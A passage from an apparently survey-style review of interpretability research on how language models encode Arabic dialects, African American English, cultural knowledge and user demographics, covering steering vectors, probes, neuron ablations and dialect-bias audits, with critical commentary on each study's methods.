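| Fanar, Syrian | 1.1 → 2.4 | 4.3 → 2.8 | 4.8 → 4.4 |

Authenticity improved in every case except Saudi Arabic in Fanar. For Moroccan Arabic in Fanar, the improvement came with a large loss of fluency, but the study's automatic judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the steered replies as more fluent than the originals.

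As the researchers varied the steered layer, the judge's formality scores fell wherever its authenticity scores rose, and they took this as confirmation that the vector shifts register. But the scoring instructions partly guarantee this result. The lowest authenticity score goes to text that is mostly standard Arabic or in another wrong variety, and the lowest formality score goes to text that is "very colloquial or dialectal". Even a respectful letter in perfect Egyptian Arabic could hardly score high on both.

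The vector could therefore contain a dialect, informality or both. The standard prompts are more informative than the dialect prompts because they don't indicate a region. With a dialect prompt, a vector that only made replies less formal might leave the model to copy the prompt's dialect. ALLaM's replies to the standard prompts, produced with a different vector for each dialect, received authenticity scores of 4.1 for Egyptian and 4.0 for Moroccan. A general informality vector would have produced the same text in both cases, and the same text can't be both authentically Egyptian and authentically Moroccan. At least in ALLaM, these vectors must therefore carry information about the particular dialect.

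They probably carry informality too, but the evidence for that is weaker. In the human ratings for ALLaM, authenticity rose by about the same amount for Moroccan and Syrian Arabic, while formality fell by 0.4 for one and 1.2 for the other. This suggests that authenticity and formality can vary somewhat independently, although different annotators rated the two dialects. Elozeiri and colleagues also mapped the average activations for ten cities. The main axis of variation ran roughly from North Africa to the Gulf. The third axis didn't follow geography, and they suggest it may reflect register.

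A better test would use simple arithmetic on the vectors. Subtracting the Cairo vector from the Rabat vector cancels what the two dialects share, including informality, and leaves the regional difference. Averaging the vectors for all the dialects keeps what they share and mostly cancels the regional differences. If that average also made a model's English replies more casual, it would be good evidence that part of each dialect vector is a general informality vector.

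### What models infer from African American English

The third possibility, a group of speakers, matters more for African American English because Americans have long attached racial stereotypes to the dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, showed that language models had learned such stereotypes. The study appeared in Nature as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). It tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with a method adapted from sociolinguistics. Given a prompt that didn't mention race, a model read a text in either African American English or Standard American English and predicted adjectives for the speaker.

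The adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, its top five adjectives were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant". The models also assigned speakers of the dialect to less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical murder trials, sentenced them to death more often. Each of eight features, including habitual "be" and the spelling of "-ing" as "-in", was enough on its own to evoke the stereotypes.

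Later models show a similar, though often modest, bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 to rate 2,019 tweets in the dialect and their standard versions on 12 traits. When the models rated each tweet separately, the standard version scored higher for articulation by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations of the paired differences, while the gap for determination was below 0.2. Showing both versions together widened most of the gaps, and in DeepSeek-V3 they grew by about half on average.

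The largest gaps were in ratings of articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, which describe a piece of writing at least as much as its writer. The prompts also asked about the tweet's content, not its writer. The ratings may therefore reflect a low opinion of the dialect as a style more than beliefs about its speakers.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect in the prompt often increased the bias when the two versions appeared together. They present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, but the two results are compatible because Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people, not a dialect. A model may have learned to speak well of African Americans but not of African American English.

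Some judgements favour the dialect. Yang gave ten reward models, which score replies during a chatbot's training, the same problems and answers, with each problem worded in each variety. Average scores were higher for the standard on algorithm problems and for the dialect on logic and planning problems. The differences were all small, but a single fixed penalty for the dialect wouldn't produce this pattern.

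### Steering against silent correction

A model can also replace a dialect without expressing an opinion of its speakers. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tests this in six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers split each tweet and its Standard English translation into an opening and a continuation, then measured which continuation the model preferred. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

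Standard continuations were more predictable for all six models, even after an opening in the dialect. The gap was largest for tweets with features such as negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". But only the standard continuations were machine-written, which may explain part of the gap. The researchers also machine-translated the standard versions back into the dialect, so comparing the two machine-written versions would remove this difference.

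To reduce the preference, they used the dialect-minus-standard direction described earlier and chose where to add it by causal tracing:

1. Add random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens that mark the dialect, such as "ain't", and run the model.
2. Run it again with the same noise, but restore the original activation at one of those tokens in one layer.
3. Measure how far this moves the model's preference back towards the dialect continuation.
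4. Repeat for every layer and choose the four where restoration helps most.

They then added the direction at these four layers, giving more weight to the layers where restoration had helped more. The table shows the results on 2,000 new pairs. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so a rise in the last column means the model has become worse at predicting standard English.

| Model | Chose dialect after dialect | Chose standard after standard | Perplexity of standard text |
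|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% → 58.3% | 89.1% → 88.7% | 26.7 → 27.9 |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% → 56.9% | 79.7% → 78.2% | 20.6 → 24.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% → 50.1% | 88.6% → 88.4% | 23.3 → 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 43.8% → 66.2% | 75.5% → 72.6% | 28.1 → 28.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 42.9% → 61.0% | 82.9% → 83.3% | 56.3 → 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% → 65.4% | 88.6% → 87.7% | 15.5 → 15.7 |

Steering made the models much more likely to continue in the dialect and, except in Phi-3, did little harm to their handling of standard English. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics changed by no more than 2.5 points. Stronger steering did more harm. At the highest strength, Phi-4 chose the standard continuation after a standard opening only 68% of the time. The figures before steering also vary between samples of tweets. Gemma 3 chose the dialect after a dialect opening 63% of the time in the main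 audit, but 43% here.

Adding the same direction at four random layers, rather than the layers selected by causal tracing, still achieved between 30% and 70% of the reduction in the models' preference for standard continuations, depending on the model. The choice of layers therefore mattered, but the preference isn't confined to a few layers.

Steering also made the models' sentiment labels more consistent. In Llama 3.1 70B, the share of tweets given the same label in both versions rose from 51% to 65%. This is puzzling, because adding the same vector to two activations leaves the difference between them unchanged. Later layers may respond less to that difference after steering, or the model may give one label to more of the tweets. Measuring label accuracy would help distinguish these explanations.

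Three members of the research team, all native speakers of African American English, compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 openings without knowing which was which. In 73% of their judgements the steered text matched the dialect better, and in 10% the unsteered text did. They also considered the dialect exaggerated or stereotyped in 35% of the unsteered continuations but only 5% of the steered ones, so making the dialect stronger doesn't have to make it more stereotyped.

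### Separating the grammar from beliefs about speakers

The audit did not test whether steering changes a model's predictions about the writer. Its matched pairs can't separate the dialect from those predictions either, because translating a tweet into standard English keeps the topic the same but removes the dialect along with any predictions based on it. The resulting direction could encode grammar, informality and a prediction that the writer is Black.

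Hofmann and colleagues found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against any departure from standard English adequately explained the stereotypes. The stereotypes are therefore specific to African American English, but it remains unclear whether a model links the grammar to them directly or through an association with a group of speakers.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, varied stated identity and dialect separately in prompts asking Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete a sentence from Wikipedia. Some prompts introduced the user as a Black man and a sales executive, while others gave the instruction in African American English without a biography. Gemma evaded the task, usually by asking for more text, 630 times after the biography and 116 times after the dialect instruction, out of about 2,200 each. A standard instruction with no biography led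 to 95 evasions, so the biography seems to have caused the difference, rather than the dialect, which Haq and Saldías describe as a "jailbreak" that bypasses safety filters. Biographies of white and Singaporean users also led to many evasions. No prompt combined a stated identity with a dialect, so the experiment can't show how the two interact.

A crossed design would vary dialect, formality and the writer's stated race independently. Native speakers would write the same messages in African American English and Standard American English, each in a formal and an informal version. The formal versions matter because most collections of African American English come from social media, where writing is often informal. Each version would then appear with no information about the writer, with a statement that the writer is Black, and with a statement that the writer is white.

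Let d be the vector for the dialect's grammar and g the vector for the group. Without information about the writer, the model may infer the group from the dialect, so the average difference between the two versions is

dialect − standard = d + pg

where p is the strength of the inference. If the prompt has already said that the writer is Black, both versions contain g, and the difference is just d. Subtracting this from the first difference gives pg, the part of the apparent dialect vector that is really a belief about the speaker. Without this correction, the dialect could look entangled with the group even in balanced data and even if the model stored the two separately.

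The calculation assumes that the model fully accepts the statement and that the statement doesn't change how the model represents the grammar. If both assumptions hold, the difference should be the same when the prompt says that the writer is white, and pg should point in the same direction as the difference between "Black" and "white" in standard messages. Stating the user's group can have effects of its own, as Gemma's evasions suggest, so the experiment should also convey the group through less direct cues other than dialect.

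With separate vectors, researchers could steer along d and check whether the model writes in the dialect without changing the traits it assigns to the speaker. They could also erase g and repeat the adjective test of Hofmann and colleagues. If the stereotypes weakened while the model still interpreted "He be working late" as describing a habit, the stereotypes would be separable from the model's processing of the grammar. If they persisted after every readable trace of the group was erased, the model would probably associate them with the dialect itself.

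## Can culture be separated from the language it is usually written in?

A model learns much of what it knows about Iran from Persian text, and people in Iran wrote most of that text. It could therefore store Iranian customs as part of its knowledge of Persian, much as it could store a dialect's grammar together with beliefs about its speakers.

"Culture" covers at least knowledge, values and manner, which a model may handle differently. Suppose a host in Tehran offers a guest tea. Cultural knowledge includes the fact that Iranians often drink tea with sugar cubes. Cultural values shape how strongly the guest should feel obliged to accept. The guest's manner, such as politely declining once or twice before accepting, is also culturally marked, and it is the closest of the three to style. Most experiments measure knowledge, some measure values, and hardly any isolate manner.

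Language is only a rough guide to culture. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), an audit of the values in models' advice, uses English prompts for both Nigeria and the United States. But on its scale from collectivism to individualism, taken from an international survey, Nigeria scores 1.94 and the United States 3.52.

### Crossing the question's language with its setting

The simplest way to separate language from culture is to ask about one country in another country's language. In *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this with BLEnD, a set of questions that test knowledge of everyday life in different countries. For example, they asked in both Chinese and English when children start preschool in China and in the United States.

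Averaged over eight models, questions about China went 8.8 points better in Chinese than in English. Questions about Indonesia went 15.7 points better in Indonesian, while for Iran there was almost no difference (0.95 points worse in Persian). These figures don't yet show that language and culture interact, because a model might simply be better at Chinese. The questions about the United States provide the comparison:

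interaction = (China in Chinese − China in English) − (US in Chinese − US in English)

Suppose a model scores 70 in Chinese and 61 in English on questions about China, and 68 in Chinese and 78 in English on questions about the United States. Using Chinese instead of English raises the first score by 9 points and lowers the second by 10, so the interaction is 9 − (−10) = 19 points. It would be zero if Chinese had helped or hurt equally on both sets of questions. Ying and colleagues report that questions about the United States also tended to go better in English, so the interaction appears in their data.

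An interaction between country and language shows that a model's use of what it knows about a country depends on the language of the question, but the model may still store the two separately. For example, it could have separate vectors for "China" and "Chinese", and later layers could recall a fact more easily when both are present. Scoring may also contribute to the interaction. BLEnD marks a short answer correct if it contains one of the local annotators' answers, so it can reject a good English description of an Indonesian snack because the annotators' translation used another name.

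Ying and colleagues also listed the most active neurons for each answer in two of the models and calculated what share appeared only when the question was in the local language. When the local language had an advantage, this share was generally higher for questions about the local country, except for Spanish. But answers about local life contain different words, so the extra neurons may be a result of the better answers rather than their cause.

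All of these questions named the country. Users often don't, and then the language may be the only clue to which country they mean. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but green when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

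Researchers asked models questions that had one American answer and one local answer, with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Models gave the local answer far more often to English questions with that sentence than to questions in the local language without it. The gap was 35 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 22 in the larger Gemma 2 27B, and it reached 68 for Bengali in Aya 8B, a model built to be multilingual. Adding a single local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, removed most of the gap.

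This is compatible with the finding that the local language helps, because the two experiments set different tasks. Ying and colleagues named the country in both versions, so their models only had to recall the fact. In the experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, the models also had to decide which country the question was about, and the language alone often did not make them choose the local one.

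### Neurons for culture

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to a culture but not to its language. They studied four models and six cultures, pairing each culture with one language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian or Persian. They used the same entropy score that was used to find dialect neurons in Arabic. The score is low when a neuron is active mainly on one kind of text.

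A neuron that is active on 30% of the Persian tokens and 2% of the tokens from each other culture has an entropy of 0.96, compared with log 6 ≈ 1.79 for a neuron that is equally active everywhere. Namazifard and Galke then took three steps:

1. Calculate the score on Wikipedia text in the six languages, and keep the lowest-scoring 1% of neurons as language neurons.
2. Calculate it again on a collection of cultural texts, and keep the lowest-scoring 1% as culture neurons.
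3. Subtract each language's set from the matching culture's set. The remainder are "pure" culture neurons.

On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were pure. When Namazifard and Galke set a culture's neurons to zero, perplexity rose on held-out texts from that culture but changed little on texts from other cultures. The pure neurons alone accounted for about 76.3% of the increase in perplexity, while zeroing random sets of neurons of the same size had almost no effect.

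The overlap between culture neurons and language neurons is evidence against their conclusion that models keep much of their cultural information apart from language. Each language's set contains at most 1% of all neurons, so if culture and language were unrelated, about 1% of the culture neurons would fall inside it, but 43.3% do. The cut-off also makes some culture neurons look more independent of language than they are, because a neuron that just misses the lowest 1% for language counts as unrelated to language.

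A bigger problem is that the Persian cultural texts are in Persian. A neuron that responds to Persian grammar will look specific to Iranian culture, and switching it off will make Persian texts harder to predict. The subtraction should remove such neurons, but it uses Wikipedia to identify them. Wikipedia is formal and descriptive, while the cultural texts include survey statements, proverbs, idioms, poetry, slang and examples of polite requests. A neuron that responds to conversational Persian could be active on the cultural texts but not on Wikipedia, so it would be counted as purely cultural even though it responds to a style in one language.

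A comparison with random neurons can't rule this out, since they have no special connection with Persian or with conversation. A better control would repeat the search with two kinds of text that have little to do with culture, such as encyclopedia articles and software manuals in the same six languages. If half of the "manual neurons" also fell outside the Wikipedia set, we would learn little about culture from the 56.7%. The ablations also needed a test on ordinary Persian text. Without it, they can't show that the model can still handle Persian when the culture neurons are off, which separation in the sense of erasure requires.

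Namazifard and Galke also found no pure neuron shared by all six cultures, and take this as a sign that cultural representations are highly specific. But a neuron that responds to every culture has high entropy, so their selection method would already have excluded it.

### Holding the language constant

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, avoided the pairing problem by searching with English questions about 16 cultures. They scored each neuron by how much it helped the model to choose the right answer:

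score = n × ∂P/∂n

Here n is the neuron's activation and P is the probability of the right answer. The product estimates how far P would fall if n were zero. They subtracted the score on the same items with the question removed, to exclude neurons that only help with multiple-choice tests. They also dropped neurons that mattered when the task was just to copy a country's name from a passage.

The table shows scores before and after Yamamoto and colleagues switched off the remaining neurons, fewer than 1% of the total. The second column covers topics that the search hadn't used, and the last covers short answers in each culture's own language. In the values test, the model has to give the majority answer to a survey question in a given country, so the test measures its knowledge of other people's values, not its own values.

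| Model | Cultural knowledge, English | Survey values | Common sense | Cultural knowledge, local languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.2 → 37.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 | 79.7 → 75.1 | 51.1 → 42.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 66.0 → 35.8 | 65.2 → 60.7 | 81.8 → 75.2 | 47.7 → 36.0 |
| Phi-4 | 63.9 → 35.1 | 65.0 → 66.5 | 80.4 → 70.6 | 48.0 → 36.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2 → 32.2 | 64.1 → 51.7 | 76.7 → 52.0 | 43.9 → 20.6 |

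Guessing would score 25 in the second column, so the models lost most of their advantage over guessing. The last column is the most relevant to language. Neurons that Yamamoto and colleagues found using only English also support answers in a dozen other languages, so models must use some of the same neurons for cultural knowledge across languages. In Llama, though, common sense fell almost as much as cultural knowledge, so its neurons are not specific to culture. Effects on the values test were also smaller and less consistent than those on knowledge.

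Searching for neurons specific to one country gave similar results. In all six models tested, switching off South Korea's neurons reduced performance most on questions about South Korea. Performance typically fell more on questions about China than on those about North Korea, even though the two Koreas share a language. Switching off Mexico's neurons, however, reduced performance most on questions about Mexico, followed by those about Spain.

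Namazifard and Galke found their culture neurons mainly in the upper layers, while Yamamoto and colleagues found theirs in the early and middle layers. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also locates most of them in the early to middle layers of three models that process images as well as text. When Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the entropy method on Gemma 3 12B, switching off the neurons it selected had a negligible effect on the model's benchmark scores. They suggest that those neurons mainly respond to patterns of tokens typical of a culture's texts, which would explain why switching them off raises perplexity but doesn't affect answers to factual questions. If they are right, the upper-layer neurons have more to do with language and style than with cultural knowledge.

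### A vector for the local answer

Veselovsky and colleagues also tried to produce local answers by steering. They computed a difference-of-means vector from questions in one language, with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Adding this vector to Gemma 2 9B in the later-middle layers made it choose the local answer more often.

A vector computed only from questions about people's names also worked on other tasks, though better on some than on others. The table shows the share of local answers.

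| Task | No steering | Names vector | Country stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 60.7% | 74.8% | 90.9% |
| Cities | 42.6% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Cultural questions written by a model | 55.7% | 63.5% | 78.6% |
| CulturalBench, an existing benchmark | 75.2% | 76.9% | 86.0% |

The gain was large for cities, which resemble names, and very small on CulturalBench. Vectors computed from English prompts also helped in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. A vector computed by subtracting English questions from their translations, neither of which mentioned a country, was less effective. This suggests that in this model, changing the language direction is a poor substitute for changing the culture direction.

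To look for a "universal" vector, they averaged the vectors for all countries but one and applied the result to the remaining country. Across five countries, the average share of local answers was 58.6% without steering, 67.1% with the universal vector, 72.7% with the country's own vector and 88.9% with the country stated. The universal vector provided about 60% of the gain from a country's own vector.

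The results for the United States suggest that such a vector doesn't only mean "not American", which was possible because one answer was always American. Using the average of the vectors for Bangladesh, France, Russia and Turkey raised the share of American answers to American questions from 59.9% to 66.4%, whereas a "not American" vector should have lowered it. Part of what the countries' vectors share therefore seems to be an instruction to answer for the place that the prompt implies. It's less clear that any of these vectors represents a culture, because "I live in Turkey" is a statement about the user, and a vector that represented only where the user lives would have the same effect in these tests.

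Steering had one advantage over naming the country when the models wrote stories. Naming the country made the stories more alike and, according to a judge model, more stereotyped. In Gemma 2 9B, steered stories were nearly as varied as those written with neither steering nor a named country, and the judge rated them less stereotyped than those written with the country named.

### Country features from sparse autoencoders

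In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to examine what such a vector might contain. They collected 4,334 statements about 22 countries and first checked that a linear probe could identify the country after they had removed its name. On Gemma 2 9B, the probe scored 53.2 out of 100, against 4.5 for guessing. A perfect score was impossible because statements such as "tea is popular" fit many countries.

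They then selected the SAE features whose activity was most informative about the country, and averaged their activity over each country's statements to produce what they call a cultural embedding. Much of its content is concrete knowledge. For example, Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey share a feature for olives and olive oil, and 18 of the 22 countries share one for tea. Features in early layers tend to respond to words such as "Indian", and those in later layers to topics such as cuisine and institutions.

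Khanuja and colleagues steered the model towards a country by subtracting the average profile of the other 21 countries from that country's profile, converting the difference back into an activation vector and adding it to the residual stream. Two judge models compared the resulting stories with stories generated from a prompt that said "I am from" followed by the country's name.

| Gemma 2 9B, compared with the prompt alone | Steering wins | Prompt wins |
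|---|---|---|
| More faithful to the culture | 48% | 24% |
| Rarer cultural details | 53% | 17% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Combining steering with the prompt did even better, winning 55% of the comparisons for faithfulness and 59% for rarity. The models evidently contain more information about many countries than a simple prompt brings out. For Egypt and Israel, however, steering alone lost to the prompt more often than it won, and it helped only when the prompt also named the country.

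The comparison is somewhat biased toward steering. For each country, the researchers chose the lowest steering strength at which the steered stories scored higher for faithfulness than the prompted ones, so the steered stories were already ahead on that score before the head-to-head comparison. The researchers also report that steering made the model's cultural defaults much more even across countries, but they measured those defaults with the same features they had amplified, so some of the improvement was guaranteed.

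### Values that change with the language

None of this shows that a model's own values follow the same pattern. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) found that models expressed fairly consistent values within one language, but could express different values when asked the same question in another. A natural explanation is that a model takes on the values of the people who speak the language of the question.

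The results Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Same Values, Different Languages?* don't fit that explanation well. The team generated 14,400 dilemmas about 12 "Chinese Social Values", including patriotism, the rule of law and friendliness, and translated them from Chinese into five languages. Models rated how readily they would choose the action that upheld the value. If Chinese brought out Chinese values, the ratings should be highest in Chinese. But when Chinese, English, Japanese and Russian were compared, the Chinese ratings weren't the highest in any of the four models. Mistral 7B averaged 63.6 in Chinese and 91.4 in Russian on a 100-point scale, a gap that probably reflects its command of Chinese more than its values.

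Xu and colleagues also computed difference-of-means vectors from options that upheld a value and options that violated it. The vectors from Chinese text strengthened support for these values in all five other languages, so they aren't tied to the Chinese language. They may not be tied to Chinese culture either. The options that violated a value generally put short-term or personal gain first, so the vectors could represent unselfishness, which people value in many places. A stricter test would set a value that is prominent in China against one that people elsewhere respect just as much.

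Stating a nationality seems to be a more dependable cue than changing the language. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) tested a system called JEV on six scales that researchers use to compare national cultures. The difference between its Saudi and American personas matched the expected order on four or five scales in English and on four in Arabic. With no persona, the difference between Arabic and English responses matched that order on only one scale in the main set-up, and on three or four when the wording or format changed. Guessing would match three on average, so even the persona results are weak evidence that JEV represents Saudi values accurately. But the personas had nearly the same effect in both languages, while the effect of language alone depended heavily on the set-up.

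### What aligning the languages erases

Developers usually want a model to know the same facts in every language. Cross-lingual alignment encourages this by making the model represent translations more similarly. This works well for questions like "What percentage of the body is water?", but "What is the emergency number?" should have a different answer in Greek than in American English.

The earlier description of an activation as the sum of a meaning vector m and a language vector l shows why the two aims conflict. When a Greek question doesn't name a country, l is the only sign that the user may be in Greece. Alignment that shrinks l gives later layers almost the same input for the Greek and English questions, so the model will tend to answer both with 911.

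Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, measured this trade-off in Gemma 3 12B with six languages. For transfer, they used translated exam questions whose answers are the same everywhere. For local answers, they used BLEnD questions without the country names. They compared four methods:

- Training on translated instructions raised exam accuracy by 0.9 points.
- Training that pulls translations together in a middle layer raised it by 2.3 points.
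- Training the model to carry its English abilities over while answering in the user's language raised it by 1.9 points.
- Steering towards English, with no training, raised it by 0.3 points.

All four methods lowered accuracy on the local questions. The third method lowered it the most, by 3.4 points, and training on translated instructions lowered it the least. The aligned models also chose American or British answers to non-English questions more often.

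Han and colleagues then compared two vectors. The first points from the other languages towards English. The second, built using the method of Veselovsky and colleagues, points from questions that don't mention a country towards the same questions with a country included. The two vectors overlapped closely in shallower layers and were nearly at right angles in deeper ones. A right angle alone is weak evidence of separation, but the overlap in the shallower layers is harder to attribute to chance.

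Steering results support the same division. The English vector helped most on exam questions at layer 20 of 48, while the localisation vector helped most on local questions at layer 28. At a middle layer of the model trained on translated instructions, the localisation vector raised local accuracy from 46.9% to 48.1% but slightly lowered exam accuracy. At layer 28, it raised local accuracy more and did not lower exam accuracy. Applying each vector at its own best layer improved accuracy on both kinds of question, so whether language and culture can be steered separately depends partly on which layers are steered.

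Steering didn't fully restore the local answers in the most strongly aligned models, and Han and colleagues conclude that alignment had irretrievably erased some cultural knowledge. But one vector's failure to restore an answer is limited evidence that the answer is gone. Putting the country names back into the questions would be a more direct test. If an aligned model then did as well as the original, information such as the Greek emergency number would still be in the model, and alignment would only have made it less likely to give that number when a question is in Greek but doesn't name the country.

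## Is a person's demographic identity stored apart from the way they write?

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot to predict how young Democrats would answer a survey question about her Hindu neighbours. The model may represent the nurse's gender and class, the group it has to simulate (young Democrats) and the group the text mentions (Hindus). These are easy to confuse, so a probe for the user's religion could be detecting the neighbours' religion instead. Only the nurse's own identity is directly connected to how she writes, but much of the evidence concerns groups that a model simulates or reads about.

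### From stated identity to names and jobs

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, designed their training prompts so that probes would have to distinguish users from the people they mention. In 2,500 synthetic prompts, users stated their gender (male or female), race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor), and also mentioned someone with different attributes, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". A probe that only detected the word "rich" would get this user's class wrong. The researchers translated a quarter of the prompts into ten other languages and trained linear probes on four open models: Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B.

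For gender, a probe's AUC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen woman's prompt a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man's, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For stated attributes, the probes' AUC was above 0.98 in the three larger models and above 0.92 in OLMo2-1B.

Another test applied the same probes to users who had given only a name or an occupation. In Magistral, the AUC was 0.989 for predicting gender from first names and 0.984 for race from surnames. Across occupations, the gender scores in the three larger models had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 with the share of women in each job in the United States. The class scores followed hourly wages less closely, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.70. The probes had not been trained to link names or jobs to groups, so these models must represent "I'm a woman" and "I'm a nurse" in partly the same way.

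The directions also affect what the models write. When a model guessed where a user's parents came from, steering along the race direction switched its answer between Nigeria and France.

Names and jobs are facts about a person, though, and people can mention them in any style. The probes may also be detecting a general association between the words "nurse" and "woman", rather than a conclusion about this user. Prompts such as "my neighbor is a nurse" would help distinguish these explanations, because the neighbor's job should not affect a probe for the user's gender.

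### Reading the user or reading the words

In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues argue that chatbots contain a "User Model" made up of linear directions for the user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status. Accurate probes alone are poor evidence for this. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined earlier probes by Chen and colleagues that had recovered these four attributes from conversations in Llama-2-Chat-13B with 91–98% accuracy. A classifier that only counted words and short strings of characters did just as well from the user's messages alone.

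The conversations came from language models playing users of a given age or class, which tends to make wording a very reliable clue to the group. The counting classifier's accuracy fell to 76–90% when it was trained on GPT-3.5 conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat ones, so it had partly learned GPT-3.5's own way of writing. In data like these, a probe can't separate the model's belief about the user from the user's style.

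The transfer from stated gender to names is harder to explain by word counts, because a classifier that had only counted words in sentences like "I'm a woman" would have learned nothing about "Emily". Steering also provides evidence that word counts can't provide. Chen and colleagues report that steering along the user directions changes both the style and content of replies. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) compressed what three models represent about the user into a smaller vector, and found that steering with it worked better than steering the full activations.

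### Gendered wording crossed with gendered names

Van Koevering and Field (2026) come closest to directly testing identity against style in *It's How You Ask*. They collected 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two ways. One version contained features that sociolinguists associate with women: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", "we" instead of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other avoided them. In a second experiment, they added an instruction to sign off with a common man's or woman's name, so each kind of wording appeared with each kind of name.

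Probes on Llama-3.2-3B identified the wording with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%. Both kinds of probe were most accurate at layer 5. Wording probes trained only on prompts with women's names, or only on prompts with men's names, were still about 98% accurate.

The paper draws two conclusions from this that are hard to reconcile. Its abstract describes names and wording as sharing a representational space, while its analysis describes their subspaces as largely orthogonal. The probe accuracies support neither conclusion, because two attributes can be most readable at the same layer whatever the angle between their directions, and holding the name constant shows only that the probe can recognise the wording without it. Comparing the two difference-of-means vectors would be a more direct test.

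The figure for names is also hard to interpret. Van Koevering and Field averaged the activations over every token in the prompt, which dilutes the effect of a name that is only one or two tokens long. On the other hand, the prompts used only twenty names, so the probe may have learned individual names instead of gender.

The models gave less formal replies, which were usually also easier to read, to requests with writing features associated with women. The name they were asked to sign off with had no significant effect. If the models had inferred that the user was a woman and simplified their replies for that reason, a woman's name should have had some effect too. The simpler explanation is that they responded to the wording as a style. But "Sign off as Emily" is weak evidence about the user, who might be drafting a letter for someone else, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of gender.

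Steering along the wording probe's direction made the model hedge more, but the text was coherent only within a narrow range of steering strengths. Van Koevering and Field attribute this narrow range to the direction's entanglement with features that coherent text depends on. Another possible reason is that they steered with a probe's weights, which worked much worse than difference-of-means vectors for switching a model's output language.

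### Several cues in one conversation

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied how models combine the multiple cues that real users give about themselves. Implicit personalisation means adapting a reply to a group that the user never named, for example after a mention of Kwanzaa or the slang phrase "no cap". GPT-4o wrote 50 sets of conversations in which the user's messages contained cues for a race, gender or age group, along with neutral versions that kept the same topics in the assistant's turns. Every conversation ended with a request for five films.

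The researchers subtracted the neutral version's last-token activation from the cued version's. They did this in layers where transplanting activations had shown that the cue mattered. The recommendations tended to change more when the resulting vector was longer, with a correlation of up to 0.87. Cues for Black users and for children changed the recommendations in all five models, while cues for White users did so in none.

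For conversations with two kinds of cue, A and B, the researchers looked for the weights that best fit

v(A and B) ≈ α v(A) + β v(B)

If the combined vector were the sum of the two single-cue vectors, both weights would be 1. For race and gender in Llama 3 8B, they averaged 0.84 and 0.80. Across all models and pairs of attributes, the best fit left a remainder about 35% as long as the combined vector. This remainder is perpendicular to the fit, so the two single-cue vectors accounted for roughly 88% (1 − 0.35²) of the combined vector's squared length.

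What adds up is mostly specific to the conversation, so this result doesn't show that the model adds a general "Black" vector to a general "female" vector. When the researchers used single-cue vectors from another conversation about the same groups, the remainder grew to about 90% of the combined vector's length, so these vectors accounted for only about 18% of the squared length. Each mixed conversation shared its cues with the single-cue versions, so the sum may largely combine the model's representation of one topic, such as Kwanzaa, with its representation of another.

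The changes in the recommendations didn't add up in the same way. Two kinds of cue together produced a change 28–38% smaller than the sum of their separate changes, measured by how much the films' plot summaries differed. For example, if a race cue alone produced a change of 0.3 and a gender cue 0.2, the two together would produce between 0.31 and 0.36 instead of 0.5. Part of this shortfall may come from the measure, because any change of wording can replace a film or two, and adding the separate changes counts that variation twice. A list of five films also has limited room to reflect both cues.

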